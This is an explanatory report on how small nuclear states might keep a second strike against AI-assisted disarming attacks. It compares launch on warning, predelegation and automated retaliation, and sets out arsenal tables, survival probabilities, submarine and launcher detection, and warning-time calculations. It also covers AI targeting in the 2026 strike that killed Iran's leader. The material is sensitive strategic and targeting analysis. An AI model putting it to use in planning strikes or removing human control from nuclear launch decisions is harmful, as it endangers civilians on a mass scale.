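# Launch on warning, predelegation and automated retaliation as small nuclear states' answers to AI-enabled disarming strikes

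## What do launch on warning, predelegation and automated retaliation do?

Launch on warning, predelegation and automated retaliation are ways for a nuclear-armed state to ensure it can still strike back when an enemy attacks its nuclear forces. A state that launches on warning fires when its sensors report an incoming attack, before any warhead has exploded. Under predelegation, a national leader authorizes subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. Automated retaliation relies on a system that issues the launch order, or passes on the authority to issue it, once set conditions hold. The United States and the Soviet Union developed such arrangements during the Cold War, when each had thousands of warheads.

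Britain, France, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have far smaller arsenals than the largest nuclear powers, so they have more reason to fear losing all their weapons in a single strike, and artificial intelligence may give them more reason still. Shanahan (2025), a retired US lieutenant general, warned in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to reliably locate mobile missile launchers and submerged submarines could undermine a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate. His warning applies most to countries with few launchers and submarines.

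### How retaliation can fail

Deterrence between nuclear-armed states depends on the threat of a second strike, which is nuclear retaliation after an enemy attack. A government that expects a second strike has little reason to start a nuclear war. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to target the other side's nuclear weapons, launchers and command system instead of its cities. Strategists call this counterforce, and a counterforce attack meant to leave the victim unable to retaliate is a disarming strike.

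Conventional weapons can also be used for counterforce strikes. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes Indian conventional strikes in May 2025 on Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear missions. India struck these bases even though both governments took care to keep the fighting below the nuclear level.

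The size of the arsenal matters a great deal. If an attacker destroyed 95 per cent of Russia's military stockpile of about 4,400 warheads, Russia would have 220 left, nearly as many as Britain owns altogether. If North Korea lost the same share of its roughly 60 warheads, it would have three left, and missile defences might stop them.

Surviving warheads are no use without an order to fire them. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state orders nuclear use or prevents it. Shanahan, following US doctrine, divides the work into five functions: managing the forces, planning their use, monitoring the situation, deciding, and carrying out the decision, whether that means starting a strike or stopping one. In a retaliation, these functions have to work in sequence while the state is under attack. Somebody must learn that the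 attack is real, a person with authority must choose a response, the order must reach the crews, and the crews must be able to check that it is genuine.

Retaliation can fail because the weapons are gone, or because nobody is left who can order their use. In *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, Arceneaux (2021) notes that the strategist John Steinbruner distinguished preemption, the destruction of weapons and delivery systems, from decapitation, an attack on the command system that may kill the leaders or merely cut them off from their forces. Arceneaux treats the two together because either one makes an arsenal unreliable. They are better kept apart when judging the postures, because a posture that fixes one problem may do nothing for the other.

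Decapitation gets less attention than preemption, though even the largest nuclear powers are exposed to it. Blair (2020), a former officer in the US missile force, wrote in *Loose Cannons* that American second-strike retaliation "leans precariously on a vulnerable command system". The United States has far more money to spend on backup communications than Pakistan or North Korea has.

### Firing before the warheads land

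Launch on warning is meant to counter preemption by firing missiles before an incoming strike can destroy them in their silos. Satellites detect the heat of missile launches, ground radars pick up the approaching warheads, officers judge whether the signals are real, and the leader decides whether to fire. The order must then reach the crews in time to launch before the warheads land. Kristensen and Korda describe how the United States and Russia require two independent methods of detection to agree before the leadership authorises a launch, a check known as dual phenomenology.

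Launch on warning is in effect a substitute for having weapons that can survive an attack. The National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified US documents, recounts a meeting in the early 1960s at which Robert McNamara, then secretary of defense, lost his temper with a general who wanted satellites for launch on warning. A witness recalled him saying that the United States would never launch on warning, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to ensure that enough survived. Building that many was at least conceivable for the United States, but a small nuclear state cannot afford thousands of missiles, which explains much of the appeal of launch on warning to such a state.

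US planners also pointed out around 1960 that a government can send bombers into the air on warning and call them back, but cannot recall a ballistic missile. Launch on warning in the strict sense is therefore a decision to start a nuclear exchange based on sensor evidence, which goes well beyond putting forces on alert.

Launch on warning can also help against decapitation, since the leader gives the order while still alive. But that works only if the warning reaches the leader in time to act on it. An attack that strikes the capital first or blinds the sensors defeats launch on warning, however ready the missiles are.

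Launch under attack is closely related to launch on warning, and sources define the two terms inconsistently. According to the National Security Archive, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined both as a launch after an attack is detected and before the first warhead arrives. Canadian Pugwash Group's *Launch on Warning* says launch under attack is also commonly understood to mean firing promptly after one or more warheads have detonated, and suggests that official spokespeople have at times used the ambiguity to deny a policy of launch on warning. In the group's *No Launch on Warning*, launch on warning requires warning from only one sensor system, while launch under attack requires confirmation from a second.

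Launch under attack differs from launch on warning in the evidence it requires. The state fires after it has confirmed the attack, in the stricter usages by the first detonations, but before the attack is over. Waiting for a detonation removes nearly all the danger of a false alarm, because a faulty satellite does not produce an explosion. But by then some weapons, and perhaps the leader, are already gone, and the remaining missiles must be tough enough to lift off amid nuclear blasts. The Soviet Union hardened some of its heavy missiles for this reason. War on the Rocks' *Revelations about Russia's Nuclear Deterrence Policy*, which discusses Russia's published principles on nuclear deterrence, lists three options: a state can launch on warning, launch while the attack is under way, or wait until it has confirmed that its targets are destroyed.

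### Supplying an order when the leader cannot

Predelegation and automated retaliation are meant to let a state fire its surviving nuclear weapons, such as those in submarines or on mobile launchers, even if a decapitation strike prevents its leaders from giving the order. Neither protects the weapons themselves, so neither helps if an attacker destroys every launcher.

Predelegation is easy to confuse with a line of succession, which settles who becomes the leader when the leader dies. The successor takes over the whole office, with the same freedom to retaliate, wait or negotiate, and needs working communications just as the predecessor did. Succession does not take effect while the leader is alive in a bunker with the lines down. A predelegated commander remains a subordinate, holds only the authority that the leader granted beforehand, and may use it while the leader is alive but out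 of contact. The conditions on that authority can be strict. According to Blair, as reported by the National Security Archive, US commanders with predelegated authority had to wait for confirmation of an attack, though they would not have waited for evidence of massive destruction.

Authority to fire also differs from the ability to fire. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, stresses that a crew may be physically able to fire without having permission. Governments can withhold the ability by storing warheads apart from missiles, by requiring several people to act together, or by fitting a permissive action link, a lock that requires a code before the weapon will arm. Narang argues that every state must hand over the ability at some point, since soldiers and not politicians launch missiles, but that states differ in when they do so. If the centre is destroyed,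 a force fails safe when its crews cannot fire without word from the centre and fails deadly when they can. A state that predelegates chooses a fail-deadly force, but predelegation has little effect unless the crews have the means to fire as well as the permission.

Automated retaliation goes further by removing the subordinate's judgement from some or all of the process. The system's builders choose conditions that would indicate a successful attack, such as nuclear explosions on the national territory together with silence from the leadership. When the sensors register those conditions, the system transmits a launch order or releases authority to a crew on duty. The Soviet Union built the best-known example, Perimeter, which the West called Dead Hand. Such a system does not need AI, since a short list of rules and some seismic and radio equipment would be enough. Many command systems now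 use AI, but Kristensen and Korda assume that they use it mainly for support work such as maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, and not for launch authority.

### From the leader's decision to the machine's

The postures fall on a single scale according to how far the launch decision has moved from a leader's considered judgement:

1. The leader waits until the attack is over and then decides.
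2. The leader decides during the attack, after detonations have confirmed it.
3. The leader decides on warning, within minutes and on sensor data alone.
4. A successor decides in the place of a dead leader.
5. A commander with predelegated authority judges whether the stated conditions hold, and fires.
6. A machine registers the conditions and passes authority to a crew, whose members must still act.
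7. A machine issues the launch order with no further human act.

The ranking is rough in the middle, because a successor with a day to think exercises more judgement than a president woken with a few minutes to decide. Launch on warning is in the upper half of the scale only because a person still gives the order. A state could automate that order too, so that missiles launched on a sensor reading without anyone deciding to launch them. Such a system would guard against both preemption and decapitation, but no person would check for a false alarm, and the system would not wait for an explosion to confirm the attack.

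In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or executing a nuclear launch. The agreement is not binding, as Shanahan notes, and no small nuclear state was a party to it. Read literally, it would not cover a trigger that works without AI.

### The always/never dilemma

Leaders want nuclear weapons that always fire when ordered and never fire otherwise, but measures that help with one goal tend to hurt the other. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma in *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* (1992). In Arceneaux's example, a state that fears a disarming strike may keep its weapons fully assembled, which makes them quick to use but removes barriers to misuse. A state that fears its own officers more may keep the weapons in pieces, which makes them slower to prepare and easier to destroy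 on the ground.

Arceneaux divides unwanted use into accidental use, which comes from mishandling, poor design or some other unintended cause, and unauthorised use, in which the people holding the weapons fire them without permission. Even a loyal commander who is about to be overrun and has no radio contact may fire without permission to keep the enemy from capturing the weapons.

Predelegation authorises some nuclear use that would otherwise be unauthorised, which solves a legal problem but leaves the practical one that more people can start a nuclear war. Automated retaliation moves the danger into the system's design, where a wrong threshold or a broken sensor can trigger a launch by mistake. Launch on warning creates a case that fits neither of Arceneaux's categories, because a leader who fires on a false alarm deliberately gives a proper order but starts a war by mistake. The Carnegie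 Endowment (2019) published an argument that time pressure on a US president creates both this risk and the risk of failing to answer a real attack, and that the president should therefore be able to order a delayed response.

### The arsenals of the small nuclear states

How much these measures matter to a country depends on what nuclear weapons it has and where it keeps them. The estimates below are Kristensen and Korda's for January 2026 and are especially uncertain for Israel and North Korea. China is included for comparison.

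| State | Warheads | Main launchers | Warheads in peacetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 290 | 48 submarine missiles in service; about 50 aircraft | Nearly all on missiles or at operational bases |
| Britain | 225 | 48 submarine missiles in service | About 40 at sea on one submarine |
| India | 190 | 88 land-based missile launchers; 48 aircraft; 16 submarine missiles | Nearly all in storage; perhaps 12 on one submarine |
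| Pakistan | 170 | 126 land-based missile launchers; 36 aircraft | In storage, apart from launchers |
| Israel | 90 | 50 land-based missile launchers; about 50 aircraft; 20 submarine cruise missiles | Probably in storage, apart from launchers |
| North Korea | About 60 | Land-based missiles from short to intercontinental range; launcher total unknown | In storage |
| China | 620 | 775 land-based missile launchers; 72 submarine missiles; 20 bombers | Nearly all in storage; perhaps 34 deployed |

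The six small states together have about 1,025 warheads, less than a quarter of Russia's stockpile. According to these estimates, none of them keeps warheads on land-based missiles in peacetime, and those missiles are the weapons that launch on warning mainly protects. To launch on warning, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea would first have to mount warheads on missiles and keep them there, at least in a crisis. China may already be doing this with a few mobile units during exercises, and it is building the satellites and radars that would let it fire before an attack lands.

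Britain and France have little use for launch on warning, because a submarine on patrol does not need to fire early to survive. They are vulnerable if the launch order doesn't get through or if the submarine is sunk. Britain guarantees only that at least one submarine is on patrol at any time. If an enemy found and sank the only one on patrol, the remaining British warheads would all be in port or in storage.

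## Could AI let a stronger state disarm a small nuclear power?

To disarm a small nuclear state, an attacker has to find all its weapons, destroy them before they are fired, and shoot down any it misses. No state has tried this against a nuclear-armed opponent. The argument that AI could make it possible is mostly that an attacker whose engineers work with capable AI might be able to afford satellites, undersea drones and interceptors in numbers that have always cost too much.

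### The argument from cost

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes this case with the United States, China and Russia mainly in mind. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, lists six things that an attacker must manage at the same time:

1. Keep the victim from launching on warning.
2. Find and sink its missile submarines.
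3. Find and destroy its mobile launchers.
4. Destroy its silos, which takes almost a direct hit.
5. Intercept the missiles that survive.
6. Overcome the nuclear taboo, the reluctance of leaders to kill civilians by the million.

Pimpale thinks cost, rather than physics, has stopped attackers so far. He measures this with the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side must spend to cancel a weapon with what the other side spends to add it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building interceptors must spend ten times as much as the side building missiles. If AI-assisted research cuts the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 while the victim's missile still costs $1 million, missile defence becomes cheaper than the missiles it stops. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, but only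 for the country that leads in AI.

Pimpale's evidence comes from the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending and overheads another 21 to 22 per cent, and AI might do most of that work. Production takes the remaining 31 to 51 per cent. Even if AI made all the research and overheads free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three, so a tenfold fall also needs much cheaper production. Pimpale thinks that will follow, because the prices of components also include research costs. A star tracker, the camera a satellite uses to work out its orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand. But Pimpale concedes in a longer technical version, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, that mass production is a large uncertainty, because much factory know-how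 is unwritten and hard to train an AI on.

The longer version says little about the small nuclear states beyond noting that an attacker would use largely the same tactics against them. Several of the six tasks are easier against these states. They have few submarines at sea, and their land-based missiles carry no warheads in peacetime, which leaves little to launch on warning. They also present fewer targets. Pimpale cites a 2006 study by political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who counted 799 points the United States would have to hit in Russia and estimated that this would take 2,890 warheads. No small nuclear state has a force nearly as large as Russia's. Britain and France, however, have the protection of an alliance, so an attacker would also have to worry about American retaliation.

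Before the current wave of AI, Lieber and Press (2017) made the broader argument in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology was eroding states' ability to hide and protect their arsenals, and that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons. States had relied on concealment and on hardening, which means putting weapons behind concrete and steel. *The New Era of Counterforce* argues that accurate missiles have undercut hardening and remote sensing has undercut concealment. AI adds to both trends but did not start them.

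### Submarines

A submarine on patrol survives because the enemy doesn't know where it is. Seawater blocks radar and radio, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines, which are very quiet, across tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who co-wrote a *Foreign Affairs* article on AI and nuclear deterrence, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in a March 2026 interview that nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other.

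AI is supposed to help by combining faint signals from many kinds of sensor. Pimpale goes through the candidates and finds a limit to each:

- Radar satellites can pick up the wake that a submarine leaves on the surface, but a boat that goes deeper or slower leaves less of one.
- Lidar, which measures distance with pulses of light, can detect a submarine within about 200 metres of the surface, but not through cloud or sea ice.
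- Magnetic sensors respond to the steel hull, but the signal falls with the cube of distance. A detector that China developed in 2017 could reach about six kilometres.
- Underwater drones could follow a submarine once something else had found it, if engineers solve their problems with power and autonomy.

He concludes that no country can find all of another's submarines today. He thinks a country with a large AI lead might build the combined system in two to four years, because much of the work is software.

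The physicist Tom Stefanick disagrees. In a study that both Pimpale and Winter-Levy discuss, he examined the likely moves and countermoves and judged that missile submarines will remain a reliable second strike for at least 20 years. A navy can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, jam sensors, or use the same new sensors to guard its own boats. Pimpale accepts that Stefanick may be right about an even race, but bases his own argument on an uneven one. In an earlier uneven race, from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy tracked Soviet missile submarines well, partly because the boats were noisy and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet Union was slow to respond.

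Much of the reassurance in this debate depends on a state having several submarines at sea. Winter-Levy stresses that an attacker must find every submarine at the same moment. That protects the United States, which normally has eight or nine at sea. Britain guarantees only one, which an attacker could try to follow from its known home port, as American submarines did with Soviet ones. A cheap drone that could do the same would threaten Britain well before sensors could find submarines anywhere in the ocean. The Royal Navy could check for a trailing drone by leading each departing submarine past friendly ships and listening posts, a practice that Soviet crews called delousing.

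### Mobile launchers and silos

Pimpale considers mobile launchers the easiest of the hidden weapons to find because they are trucks that travel on roads. Commercial radar satellites can already image moving vehicles of that size through cloud. One passes over a given region about every 30 minutes, so a crew can wait under cover and drive between passes. A larger constellation would close those gaps, and the United States plans to start launching one in 2028. Pimpale does not see AI as the limiting factor and expects it mainly to speed up manufacturing a little, combine images from different satellites and make more exotic sensors possible. Winter-Levy sees a larger role for AI. He says the United States probably already collects more data than its analysts can digest, and AI could process it faster and shrink the area an attacker has to bombard around each suspected launcher, which would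 save warheads.

Hiding a truck is also cheap. Thomas MacDonald's 2025 study of the problem, which both sides cite, lists mountain valleys that block radar, nets over roads, jammers and decoys. Covering a stretch of road with metal mesh hides trucks from radar if the holes are small enough to stop the waves, and a layer of cloth hides them from cameras. Pimpale thinks a defender could put up such covers within months. He also describes sensors that detect truck exhaust leaking through the mesh, but nobody has built one sensitive enough to pick out a single launcher from orbit.

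Pimpale counts only Russia and China as owners of mobile intercontinental missiles, which leaves out North Korea. North Korea's launchers would be easier to find because the country is small, with fewer roads to hide on, and an enemy with bases next door could use drones as well as satellites. Pimpale doubts that drones would survive Russian or Chinese air defences, but North Korea's are weaker. Its best protection may be enough warning to move the launchers out of their garrisons before an attack. In a surprise attack, the launchers and warheads would still be at sites that the enemy may have mapped in advance.

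This is not possible for silos because their positions are known. Silos matter less to small nuclear states, whose land-based missiles are mostly carried on vehicles, but the greater accuracy that threatens silos also threatens bunkers and storage sites. Pimpale reports Lieber and Press's finding that a 5-kiloton warhead can destroy a hardened silo if the missile's circular error probable, the radius within which half the shots fall, is 50 metres. At 10 to 15 metres, 0.3 kilotons would be enough. Some short- and medium-range missiles already achieve 50 metres, but no intercontinental missile does.

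Smaller warheads might also weaken the nuclear taboo. A 1986 study of an attack on American silos with half-megaton warheads estimated 2.2 to 14.9 million deaths from fallout. Pimpale thinks very small, accurate warheads could reduce the deaths from a counterforce strike to tens of thousands. That estimate assumes targets far from towns, and Pakistan and North Korea may not have enough empty land for that. Conventional weapons might weaken the taboo more. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a 2026 roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review*, raises the concern that an attacker using only conventional weapons might expect its victim to hesitate before retaliating with nuclear ones.

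### Missile defence

Missile defence matters because no search will find every weapon. The United States has 44 interceptors to protect its territory from intercontinental missiles, each with about a 55 per cent chance of hitting an incoming warhead. A single American, Russian or Chinese submarine could fire more warheads than that system can handle. The system has a better chance against a handful of North Korean missiles. Lalwani thinks it would probably stop a lone missile, but that its hit rate would fall steeply against a barrage.

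Pimpale wants to add interceptors in orbit, which would hit missiles as they climb, before they release warheads and decoys. Only a few interceptors would be in the right place at any moment because they circle the Earth, so he estimates that stopping one missile would take about 10,000 of them. Stopping ten missiles launched together from the same spot would take about 100,000. He estimates that this fleet would cost $20 billion, with half spent on the interceptors at $100,000 each and half on launching them at $100 per kilogram. He gives the current launch price as about $1,600 per kilogram, which would bring the launch cost alone to $160 billion. Based on 1988 estimates for a similar American programme, adjusted for inflation, the interceptors would cost another $88 billion to $147 billion. His figure therefore depends on large cuts in both launch and interceptor prices that have yet to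 happen. Winter-Levy mentions a US proposal that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might block North Korea's missiles, though not Russia's.

The rule about missiles fired from one spot largely applies to a whole country as small as North Korea. All of its launchers are under much the same patch of sky, so missiles they fired together would use up the same few interceptors. North Korea's small territory therefore makes its launchers easier to find but its missiles harder to shoot down from orbit.

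Missile defences are also vulnerable to decoys, which cost much less than interceptors. To learn to tell decoys from warheads, an AI system needs reliable data on the decoys, which the small state has good reason to hide or falsify. That state could also avoid missile defences by smuggling a weapon in or sending it underwater.

### How close to perfect an attack must be

Suppose a state has N weapons in separate places, and an attacker destroys each one with probability k. If the attempts are independent, the attacker destroys all of them with probability k^N, so the chance that at least one survives is 1 − k^N. With 50 weapons and k at 0.95, that chance is 0.92. With k at 0.99, it is still 0.39.

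| Weapons in separate places | k = 0.90 | k = 0.95 | k = 0.99 | k = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| 200 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.18 |

An attacker who wants a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 50 weapons needs k, the chance of destroying each one, to be about 0.998. Because k combines several steps, an attacker who finds 97 per cent of the weapons and destroys 98 per cent of those has a k of only 0.95.

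N is the number of separate targets, which can be much lower than the number of warheads. Pakistan has about 170 warheads, but while they are in storage an attacker needs to hit only the storage sites. Once Pakistan has loaded its 126 land-based launchers and spread them out, N is above 100. For Britain's patrolling force N is 1, so the force's survival depends on how well one submarine hides. AI can hardly change N, but it might raise k, which would affect states with few separate targets first.

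The formula is also wrong when one cause affects every weapon at once. If an attacker's detection software finds every weapon 95 per cent of the time, but is fooled by a new kind of decoy and finds none the other 5 per cent, each weapon still has a 95 per cent chance of destruction. The chance that at least one survives, however, falls from 92 per cent to 5 per cent, and in those cases all 50 survive. Shared failures can hurt the defender too. If an attacker cuts the command system so that no crew receives an order, the surviving launchers cannot retaliate unless their crews already have authority to fire.

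Missile defence gives the attacker a second chance to stop each weapon. If it stops a surviving missile with probability d, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (k + (1 − k)d)^N. If each interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of success, d is about 0.80 with two interceptors per missile and 0.96 with four. With 50 weapons and k at 0.95, the small state's chance of landing at least one falls from 0.92 without missile defence to 0.40 with two interceptors per missile and 0.10 with four. On average 2.5 missiles would survive the first strike, so 44 interceptors would usually be enough to fire four at each. This assumes that each missile carries one warhead and no decoys, that the interceptors fail independently, and that the missiles are aimed at the United States. North Korea could instead fire shorter-range missiles at South Korea or Japan, which those 44 interceptors do not protect.

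By these sums, a small arsenal already seems to be in some danger from a strong attacker, and modest improvements in k could matter a lot. Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply that no leader would know the value of k. An attacker cannot rehearse a strike on real submarines or test malware on a rival's real command network, because the rival might mistake the test for the start of an attack. Lalwani asked 80,000 Hours listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon, and doubted that the president would trust it enough to act. She also cited the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that AI can improve deception as well as detection.

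The strength of this reply depends on what the attacker is willing to lose. Many academics hold that even a few surviving weapons make victory meaningless. US policy has long allowed for damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. An attacker who thinks that way does not need to be certain of destroying every weapon. A strike that destroyed 90 per cent of a 50-weapon arsenal would leave five weapons, before any interception. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a chapter from a symposium held by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes an optimistic school that holds that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly. The optimists are probably right about most crises, but their argument is weakest when the attacker believes the other side is about to use its weapons anyway.

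Winter-Levy acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that windows of vulnerability could open if AI improves faster than states can adapt. Other countries can see a new satellite constellation and start putting up nets, but they may not notice when an intelligence agency gets better software for analysing the pictures it already collects. A government in Pyongyang or Islamabad would then have to estimate k and would have good reason to estimate high. The roundtable introduction describes the danger to mobile missiles and submarines as only "some additional risk", yet predicts that states may respond by launching on warning or delegating authority to commanders. A small state may make such changes long before anyone could disarm it.

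### The strike on Iran's leader

The clearest recent evidence concerns decapitation. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a war against Iran, and an Israeli strike killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at his compound in Tehran. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the attack provides little evidence of how well an enemy could find warheads, or whether it would dare to strike a leader who could retaliate with them.

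Shalev and Diamond (2026), in *Hacked traffic cameras and US intelligence*, reported for CNN that Israel had hacked Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier. An Israeli source told them that the footage went into an AI-powered "target production machine" along with intercepted messages, satellite images and agents' reports. The system produced a 14-digit grid coordinate, and a team of people checked its recommendations. JNS's *Israel 'hacked' Tehran's traffic cameras to pinpoint Khamenei's location*, which relays a *Financial Times* account, adds that algorithms compiled the bodyguards' addresses, shifts and routes. Israel also disrupted about ten phone towers so that nobody could warn the bodyguards.

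It is hard to say how much AI contributed to this success. The accounts come from unnamed officials, some of whom may want to advertise the system, and people supplied a decisive part of the intelligence. The CIA learned that Khamenei would attend a meeting that morning, the Israelis moved the attack forward, and a human source confirmed where he was, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israel hacked Tehran's traffic cameras to track Khamenei*, another summary of the *Financial Times* report. AI probably helped most by working out the routines that made a single tip usable.

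Killing Khamenei did not stop Iran from fighting back. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, *Newsweek*, 2026), US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled targeting platform, and 13,000 within a month. Almost nine months into the war, Iran, now led by Khamenei's son, was still attacking US forces in the region. The campaign was not an attempt to destroy every launcher in one blow, so it gives no value for k. But a nuclear state could do far more harm than Iran has done if even a tiny part of its force survived.

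Iran had time to replace its leader, but a small nuclear state under attack might have only minutes. Pimpale guesses that decapitation would delay the largest nuclear powers' retaliation by about ten minutes, because they have arrangements for passing on authority to launch. A state where one person holds all the authority could take much longer to retaliate, or never do so.

Khamenei had survived the war of June 2025. Israel's defence minister said there was no opportunity to kill him then, and Israeli officials believe he was sheltering in bunkers and had gone silent. A nuclear-armed leader could hide in the same way, but his officers would then struggle to warn him, and he would struggle to send them an order.

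## Can a small state launch before the attack lands?

A leader who is alive and in contact with the missile crews can still lose the missiles if the order comes too late. Launch on warning works only if the missiles are clear of the target area before the first warhead arrives. Whether a state has time for that depends mainly on how far away the attacker is, and some small nuclear states are so close to their likely enemies that no equipment would give them enough time.

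### Counting the minutes

Satellites usually give the earliest alert. According to the US Department of Defense's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, China's warning satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. At short range, a radar may be quicker. India imported one from Israel that could detect a Pakistani missile and work out its course within 110 seconds of launch, according to an article in Scientific American.

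Officers then have to rule out a test, a satellite launch or a broken sensor, which can be slow. According to the same article, US scientists once spent eight minutes establishing that a warning of a Soviet launch was false. *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) summarises the US military's written procedures for this work, which cover who reports a warning to whom, how staff deal with sensor errors and failures, and how they report nuclear explosions. A small state would need similar rules and people who had practised them.

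The leader must then decide whether to fire. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study Congress requested of how much time a US president would have, draws on interviews with 33 experts. It describes advisers alternating between working out what is happening and weighing responses, with the president always free not to fire. With only a few minutes available, the advisers might get through this once, or not at all.

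After the decision, the order has to reach the crews, who check it and launch. RAND, a US research organisation, estimated in 1975 that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision (National Security Archive, *Launch on Warning Nuclear Strategy and Its Insider Critics*, 2019).

The time left for assessment and decision is T − a − l, where T is the attacking missile's flight time, a is the time until the alert arrives and l is the time from decision to safe launch. For an intercontinental missile, T is about 30 minutes, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit organisation. It can be a little longer, as in *Minuteman Trajectory Simulation* (2016), where the warhead re-enters the atmosphere just over 35 minutes after launch. NTI estimates that a Pakistani Shaheen missile would reach New Delhi in about seven minutes.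 Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana calculated in *Early Warning in South Asia* (2003) that a flight between India and Pakistan could take as little as five minutes.

Pimpale puts the flight time of a submarine missile on a low trajectory at ten minutes over 2,000 km. Basic orbital mechanics gives a similar figure. Leaving aside air resistance and the time the motor burns, the path that needs the least speed over that distance starts at about 4.1 km per second, roughly 40 degrees above the horizontal, and takes nearly 12 minutes. A missile that starts at 4.3 km per second and about 27 degrees takes nine, and the motor burn adds a minute or so. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, found that existing American and ex-Soviet submarine missiles could fly low paths with flight times comparable to the time needed to launch an intercontinental missile. They also examined the drawbacks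 of flying low, which include more heating and less accuracy.

The table uses the slower end of the range for China's satellite alert time for the longer flights, and the Indian radar's alert time, rounded up, for the South Asian flights. The 3,000 km flight time comes from the same kind of calculation as the submarine check.

| Attack | Flight time (minutes) | Until alert | From decision to safe launch | Left to assess and decide |
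|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missile | 30 | 4 | 7 | 19 |
| Missile over 3,000 km, ordinary path | 15 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Submarine missile over 2,000 km, low path | 10 | 4 | 7 | −1 |
| Pakistani Shaheen fired at New Delhi | 7 | 2 | 7 | −2 |
| Shortest flight between India and Pakistan | 5 | 2 | 7 | −4 |

A negative number means the warhead would land before the defender's missiles had launched, even if the leader decided instantly. If the alert takes four minutes and the launch takes seven, this happens whenever the attacking missile's flight is shorter than 11 minutes. On an ordinary path, that includes any missile fired from within about 1,800 km.

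The seven-minute estimate may be too long, since a missile can probably escape the blast before it reaches high altitude. If four minutes were enough, the submarine attack would leave two minutes to assess and decide, and the attack on New Delhi would leave one. But the table is optimistic in other ways, because it leaves out the time needed to put warheads on the missiles, get crews to their posts and fuel the missiles.

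The 19 minutes for an intercontinental missile also shrink if the leader waits for radar to confirm the satellite warning. Radar can't see over the horizon. In the Minuteman simulation the warhead peaks about 1,640 km up, roughly halfway to the target, and at that height a radar can detect it from about 4,100 km away. A radar near the target would first detect it around the midpoint of its flight or later, with at most 17 or 18 minutes left. Launching takes seven of those, which leaves the leader about ten at best. The United States gains time by placing radars far forward, in Alaska, Greenland and Britain, but few small states have territory or allies in the right places.

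AI can help with only part of this time budget. Software might speed up sorting real launches from false ones and briefing the leader, which would help when there are 19 minutes or even four. When the time left is negative, even a machine that fired the moment the alert came in would be too late.

### Who has the equipment

*Launch-On-Warning and China's Nuclear Posture* (Hooda, 2020) lists three requirements for launch on warning: weapons on alert with their warheads attached, early warning, and strong command links. The command links are the hardest to judge from outside, because governments reveal little about how their leaders would reach missile crews during an attack. A link that works in peacetime may also fail once an attack begins, since the attacker has a strong reason to cut it first.

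Chambers and colleagues describe an American warning system made up of long-range radars on three coastlines, an older set of infrared satellites, the newer set replacing it, and a separate network that detects nuclear explosions. None of the six small nuclear states is known to have infrared warning satellites in service. Some can draw on American systems. One of the American radars is in Britain, and France could receive American launch data as a member of NATO. The United States has also kept a missile-tracking radar in Israel since 2008.

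| State | Own warning satellites | Radars and allied data | Land-based missiles ready to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | None known | Hosts a radar in the US network | Has none |
| France | None known | US data through NATO | Has none |
| Israel | None known | Own missile-tracking radars; a US radar on its territory | Warheads probably in storage |
| India | None known | Israeli-made radar | Warheads in storage, but newer missiles could carry them permanently |
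| Pakistan | None known | No long-range warning radar known | Warheads in storage |
| North Korea | None known | No long-range warning radar known | Warheads in storage |
| China | Several, still growing | Several large radars | Over 100 loaded silos; most warheads thought to be in storage |

India has moved furthest of the six towards missiles that are ready to fire. It tested its Agni-P missile, which has a range of about 2,000 km, from a sealed canister. The Express Tribune's *South Asia's missile madness and the way forward* explains that a canister lets a state keep the warhead attached to a ready-to-use missile. A canister doesn't prove that India does this, but it would remove one of the slowest steps before launch if India ever stopped storing its warheads separately.

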